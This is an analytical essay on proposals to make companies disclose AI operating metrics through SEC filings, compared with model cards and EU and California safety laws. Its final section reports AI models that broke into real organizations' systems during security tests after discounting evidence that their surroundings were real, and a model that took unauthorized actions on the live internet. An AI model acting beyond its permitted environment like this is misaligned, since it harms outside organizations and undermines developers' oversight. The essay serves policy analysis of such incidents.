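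The figures suggest that companies mostly use 8-Ks to announce good news about AI. They don't show that companies are withholding bad news, because they measure only the tone of what companies filed. A company that concealed ten AI failures could have filings as positive as those of a company that had none. Announcements of new contracts probably sound positive in any industry, and Strauss and colleagues don't compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects. A negative filing might also be about poor sales rather than a faulty model. To estimate what companies withhold, researchers could list known AI failures at public companies and check how many led to an 8-K.

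Strauss and colleagues also argue that big technology companies need a 10-K requirement because they account for so few of the filings. Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. But each of the five made roughly two to three times the average number of filings per company in the data, which is about 4.5.

A better argument for the 10-K section is that the largest companies can have failures that affect many people without any single failure being large enough to require an 8-K. A $6 million loss might be material to the hypothetical lender, but it would be trivial to Microsoft.

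Existing 10-Ks provide stronger evidence of a gap, because many companies name AI as a risk but evidently tell investors little about it. Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their latest annual reports in 2024. Strauss and colleagues also cite an academic study that found such disclosures were mostly boilerplate, and letters in which SEC staff repeatedly asked companies for more detail.

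Strauss and colleagues cite a tracker with 92 US cases about AI, and count securities class actions over allegedly false or misleading statements about AI. There were 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. They call the growth "near exponential", but two full years and part of a third is too short a period to establish that. The cases may also show that investors can use existing law against companies that mislead them.

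### Harm that investors don't bear

Materiality protects investors. Suppose the lender's model instead overcharges 400 borrowers by $500 each. Some might miss their rent, but the total of $200,000 is only 0.25% of the lender's annual profit, so the lender could reasonably decide not to file an 8-K. But if most of the 400 belonged to one ethnic group, the risk of a discrimination case might make the error material.

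When a company's products harm people, its investors can lose money through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. In May 2025, a court allowed *Garcia v. Character.AI & Google* to proceed, a case alleging that a chatbot's messages encouraged a teenager's suicide. A company facing such a claim may have to disclose it to investors, but only after the harm has happened.

This link is weaker when nobody can trace the harm to a particular company, or when the harm is larger than the company could pay for. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so an investor who cares only about returns has no reason to count damage beyond that. Strauss and colleagues accept that company disclosure can't fully address opaque systems or harms whose causes are hard to establish. They still prefer materiality to capability thresholds as a starting point, because courts and investors already understand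 it.

### Small companies

In 2023, O'Reilly wanted much smaller companies to disclose, but this plan would leave most of them out. A start-up with 40 shareholders and $50 million in funding would not have to report, even if its chatbot gave bad medical advice to millions of people.

The omission does at least address part of an objection from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues on the firm's behalf that disclosure mandates burden start-ups most. A large company can give the work to its legal department, while a start-up may not have a single lawyer. Penalties for mistakes add to the cost. Perault gives no estimate of these costs, but they plausibly fall more heavily on small companies, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's revenue.

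His argument applies better to small companies that have already listed. Smaller companies file most of the AI-related 8-Ks in the project's data, so they would probably do much of the extra work. Some start-ups would also be affected indirectly, since a listed lender would want detailed information from any start-up whose model it used.

Perault also raises a constitutional objection. US courts are most likely to allow compulsory commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation, because it forced them to express views on disputed subjects. The SEC could fairly easily defend a requirement to report an outage. It would have more trouble defending a requirement to provide the monetization narrative, or to count harmful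 outputs if companies disputed the definition of harm.

### Why compulsory disclosure can fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which disclosure laws fall short. There is a specification gap when the information a law requires doesn't serve the law's stated purpose. There is an enforcement gap when nobody makes sure that companies comply or that their disclosures are true. There is an impact gap when people receive accurate information but nothing changes. The paper is about the disclosure of AI training data, but much of its evidence comes from older laws on other products.

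US food labelling rules are an example of poorly enforced disclosure. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random testing, and the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Securities law has stronger enforcement, with a dedicated regulator, compulsory financial audits and investors who can sue. But auditors have far more experience checking revenue than checking the rate of harmful AI outputs.

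Investors are also better able than most consumers to use the information disclosed to them. Shen and colleagues cite federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and fail to curb predatory lending. Professionals read company filings, and they can explain them to everyone else and sell the shares if they dislike what they find.

Companies can still satisfy a disclosure law by reporting too much. After US food companies had to start declaring sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. The long, vague AI warnings in 10-Ks may have a similar cause. A company protects itself from lawsuits by mentioning every conceivable risk, and readers can't tell which ones its managers worry about.

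The specification gap is the most serious of the three for the project. The project says its purpose is to address the harmful effects of commercial AI on society, but the legal test it chose is whether information matters to investors. Better enforcement can't close that gap, because a company could comply perfectly and still leave out most harm to other people.

### Where the SEC stands

The SEC has had a chance to adopt something like the first step. On 4 December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee, which can recommend rules but not make them, voted for guidance on AI disclosure. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report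 how they use it where material. Its draft would have fitted these disclosures into existing parts of Regulation S-K, so it asked for less than Strauss and colleagues did.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea at the same meeting. He said existing rules already require companies to report material AI information, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). The project made his position easier to defend when it wrote in its December 2025 wishlist for a possible Anthropic share sale that "no new rules are needed". Its own evidence from 10-Ks is the best reply to him, since companies wrote those vague warnings under the existing rules.

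Atkins has since pressed for less disclosure generally. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that he wants the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, with requirements that focus on financial materiality and suit a company's size. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw the agency's 2024 climate rules, which Strauss and colleagues had cited as a successful precedent, although litigation had already delayed parts of them. In November 2026, the SEC also proposed to cut what companies disclose about executives' pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

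The fifth step looks even less likely under the present leadership. Newsroom America reported that the SEC held a meeting in September 2026 on proposals for the "responsible retailization of private markets", which means giving ordinary investors more access to private investments. Strauss and colleagues want companies that draw heavily on the public's savings to accept public reporting in return.

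The SEC also wants to let companies report less often. Under a proposal of 5 May 2026, they could replace their quarterly reports with one six-month report on a new Form 10-S, as Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026) explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*. They would still file a 10-K each year, and 8-Ks when material events occurred. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change, claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that more than 200,000 people commented and 99% opposed it. The proposal was still not final on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton reported in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that a group of professors thought it overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

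Strauss and colleagues care more about what companies report than how often. If quarterly reports are no longer required, they want stronger 8-Ks and 10-Ks in return, but the SEC has not offered this for AI disclosures. O'Reilly also has a financial interest in this debate as an investor in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which campaigned against compulsory quarterly reports. Its proposal may have prompted President Trump to call for twice-yearly ones. The working paper discloses O'Reilly's investment in a footnote.

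His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but less frequent reporting would work badly for operating metrics. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss in the third. A listed company that reported twice a year could omit such a change from its regular reports until the following year's 10-K. An 8-K might not fill the gap, because a harmful-output rate that rises gradually over six months may never produce a single event for the company to report.

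## How the proposal differs from model cards and safety regulation

AI developers already publish a lot about their models without the SEC requiring it, mostly in model cards. The largest must also report under new safety laws in the European Union and California. The project thinks both kinds of reporting leave out what happens when a company runs AI as a business.

### What a model card contains

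In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with a model. Its nine sections cover basic model details, intended uses, factors that may affect performance, choice of measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They were mainly worried that averages can hide failures. For example, a face recognition system can work well overall but badly for darker-skinned women, so they wanted separate results for each group and for combinations of groups.

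The developer decides what goes into a model card. Mitchell and colleagues let companies tailor the sections and keep proprietary training techniques secret, and they accept that some won't be able to describe their training data. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, distinguishes model cards from system cards, which describe a whole product, often one that combines several models. System cards are supposed to take more account of how people use the product, but the developer still writes them.

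A model card usually describes a model at release, while an operating metric tracks it in use. Suppose a developer releases a medical chatbot with a card that reports errors on 2% of 1,000 test questions. Six months later, many parents are asking about children's doses, which the test hardly covered, and the chatbot gets 6% of real questions wrong. The card is still accurate about the test, but someone has to check answers from real conversations to find the 6% error rate. The project wants companies that do this to publish the result.

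### The project's complaints about voluntary disclosure

The AI Disclosures Project's direct criticism of model and system cards is brief. Its March 2025 essay on disclosures lists "non-standardized data cards and system cards" among the ways each major AI company decides for itself what to tell the public. Two months later, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) wrote that model cards give only limited, high-level information, and that system cards acknowledge the risk of persuasive models but without matching safeguards.

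O'Reilly's other complaints don't mention model cards and apply to them only by inference. In 2023, besides criticizing the lack of comparability, he objected that companies offered "only general assurances" about safety. In his essay on accounting standards, he wanted to look beyond "evals that are used for marketing purposes", meaning test results that help to sell a model. Test results fill much of a typical card, and a company that chooses its own tests can choose ones its model does well on.

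The complaint about general assurances is the weakest of these. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often say too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score could partly reflect memorized answers.

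### How much research covers AI in use

The project's evidence on what happens after release comes from the *Real-World Gaps* study. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They then searched the titles and abstracts of the full collection for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". A company with half of a paper's authors got credit for half a paper.

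On this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) dealt with the high-risk areas. Companies produced nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Company research was also cited more, about 120,000 times compared with 79,000 for university research.

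These percentages are shares of all generative AI research, including papers on how to make models faster or cheaper, so low figures are not very surprising. A keyword search will miss papers that use different words. The study also left out system cards, where companies discuss persuasion, so it can't show how much companies know about the problem.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Poor access to data may explain more of it, since universities have no product to protect and their share was only two percentage points higher. To improve access, the study would give approved academics limited samples of telemetry and let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies and researchers would get some protection from lawsuits.

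### Can voluntary reporting work?

The Transparency Index gives the project better support. Wan and colleagues scored the 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. The information on use and effects is close to what the project wants reported.

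The fall partly reflects new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025, even though it was one of the top scorers.

Social media companies went through something similar. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, describes how the number of technology and telecommunications companies publishing transparency reports grew from 6 in 2012 to 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting from the major platforms then declined steeply. When the EU made such reports compulsory, X had to disclose figures that a company would be unlikely to volunteer. It had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of several other languages, including Polish and Dutch.

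Voluntary reporting has advantages, however. Companies can change it as quickly as they change their products, and they can publish uncertain findings that their lawyers might cut from a securities filing. They can also disclose more in response to pressure. Between the first two editions of the index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, largely because researchers asked for it.

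The project accepts some of this. In *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*, it suggested that Anthropic could lead by disclosing voluntarily, without waiting for regulators, which would win it credibility and put pressure on competitors. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a law journal article, made much the same argument about Anthropic and OpenAI. The index shows little sign of that pressure so far. In 2025, Anthropic's disclosures scored on nearly every indicator that OpenAI's did, and on others too, yet OpenAI's total had fallen by 14 points in a year.

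A more organized voluntary scheme comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups. It first reviewed the formal reports of 50 large companies, and its *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found almost no numbers in them about AI's effects on people and society. Some companies mentioned that they had published model cards but did not give the cards' results.

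The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, asks companies to report on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It goes further than the project's SEC plan because it covers "impact materiality", meaning information that matters to people the company affects, whether or not it matters to investors. The lender that overcharged 400 borrowers would therefore have reason to report the overcharging. But the draft creates no new duties and lets each company choose its metrics, so it would do little to make companies' reports comparable. It also says that many of AI's effects are not suited to numerical measurement, a caution that applies to the project's proposal too.

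The draft's guide to the readers of each document also shows a weakness in a plan built on securities filings. It lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as primary readers of model and system cards, but says safety researchers make only limited use of SEC filings. Investors need different documents from researchers looking for dangerous behaviour, so better 10-Ks would not replace good cards.

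### Market risk against capability thresholds

The project starts from companies' commercial incentives, while safety regulation usually starts from what a model might be able to do. A safety law sets a capability threshold, such as an amount of training compute, and requires developers above it to assess and report severe risks.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, describe two stories about AI risk. In one, a superintelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the other, companies competing for profit and market share cause harm. Strauss and O'Reilly say only the second belongs in corporate filings. They borrow computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", and conclude that its risks are also normal and come from markets.

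The AI Disclosures Project prefers materiality to what Strauss and colleagues call "arbitrary technical thresholds" in their working paper on the SEC. A modest model that keeps lonely teenagers talking all night could do a lot of harm without coming near a compute threshold. But materiality can miss a very capable model that a company hasn't released. Such a model has no customers and earns nothing, so it may not affect the business until something goes badly wrong.

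The two stories are also less separate than Strauss and O'Reilly suggest. Competition could lead to loss of control by pushing a company to release or test a dangerous model too soon. At least part of the first story now appears in a corporate filing, where Anthropic warns investors about AI dramatically speeding up progress.

The project used to be less dismissive of safety regulation. In its founding statement at the SSRC, it said that existing frameworks paid too little attention to competition, and also that risks might change as models became more powerful. O'Reilly had already accepted early rules for irreversible decisions and national security in his 2023 essay. In 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly conceded that disclosure won't fix every AI risk, but they didn't say what should deal with the others.

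### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act is binding. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025.

| | EU Act and code | California's SB 53 | The project's SEC plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Listed companies, and large private ones if the rules change |
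| At a model's release | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data and, for the most powerful models, a risk report to the EU's AI Office | A public report on intended uses and restrictions, to which large developers add their assessments of catastrophic risk | Nothing specific to a release |
| Safety policy | A risk framework sent to the AI Office | A public risk framework from large developers | A yearly account of AI governance and testing in the 10-K |
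| What counts as an incident | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A meaningful effect on the business |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Four business days after the company finds the incident material |
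| Who reads incident reports | The AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Everyone |

Both laws would apply to a dangerous model sooner than the SEC plan, because their requirements don't depend on whether the model affects the company's business. Both largely limit access to incident reports to officials, whereas anyone can read an 8-K. Neither law requires companies to regularly publish refusal rates, harmful outputs or what they train their models to optimize for. The project is right that this leaves a gap, although its SEC plan doesn't require that information either.

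### When models broke into real systems

A severe failure can happen before it affects any metric that managers watch. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that three of its models had compromised three organizations' real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the models was an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend to release. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden data. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

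Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six of them. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic checked its logs only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, Anthropic counted four incidents. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

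Commercial pressure is at best a partial explanation. The immediate causes were the misconfiguration and the models' own conduct, since Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. A less hurried company might have checked the test environment more carefully or read its logs before July, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that haste or cost-cutting was to blame. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial motive, had a comparable incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, although in that case the model had been given internet access deliberately.

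The proposed reports would almost certainly not have revealed the break-ins in April. Anthropic was still private, so only the project's fifth step would have required it to file an 8-K, and it couldn't have reported an incident it hadn't noticed. It sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1 on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), after the first break-in but before it had found any of them. The safety metrics on the project's wishlist would not have helped much either. Refusals and harmful outputs in customer use would have looked the same, because no customer was involved. Even a failure rate for the tests would have been only about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500.

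A listed company in Anthropic's position might have judged the incidents material once it knew about them, because they could lead to lawsuits or lost business. It would then have disclosed to investors in an 8-K roughly what Anthropic voluntarily published on its website.

The safety laws might not have done much better. SB 53's definition of a critical incident probably doesn't cover a break-in that injures nobody and doesn't involve deceiving the developer. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer, but someone would have had to judge these breaches serious. Under either law, a developer can't report a breach it hasn't found.

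The project's best available reply is in O'Reilly's 2023 essay, though he wrote it three years before the incidents and applying it to them is an inference. He complained that regulators could barely see how companies stress-test their models, supported a public ledger of incidents, and suggested testing by outside laboratories. Under such a scheme, a developer would have to search its test logs regularly and publish what it found, whether or not investors cared. The events of July partly support this, since one company's disclosure led another to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed in its logs for up to three months.

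But under this reply, materiality would no longer be the test for what companies must report. The reporting would also have revealed the April break-in only after it happened. To prevent a break-in, somebody has to check that a test system is cut off from the internet before a model with its safeguards removed starts attacking it. Requiring that check would be a safety rule of the kind O'Reilly was prepared to accept in 2023 for decisions that are hard to undo.
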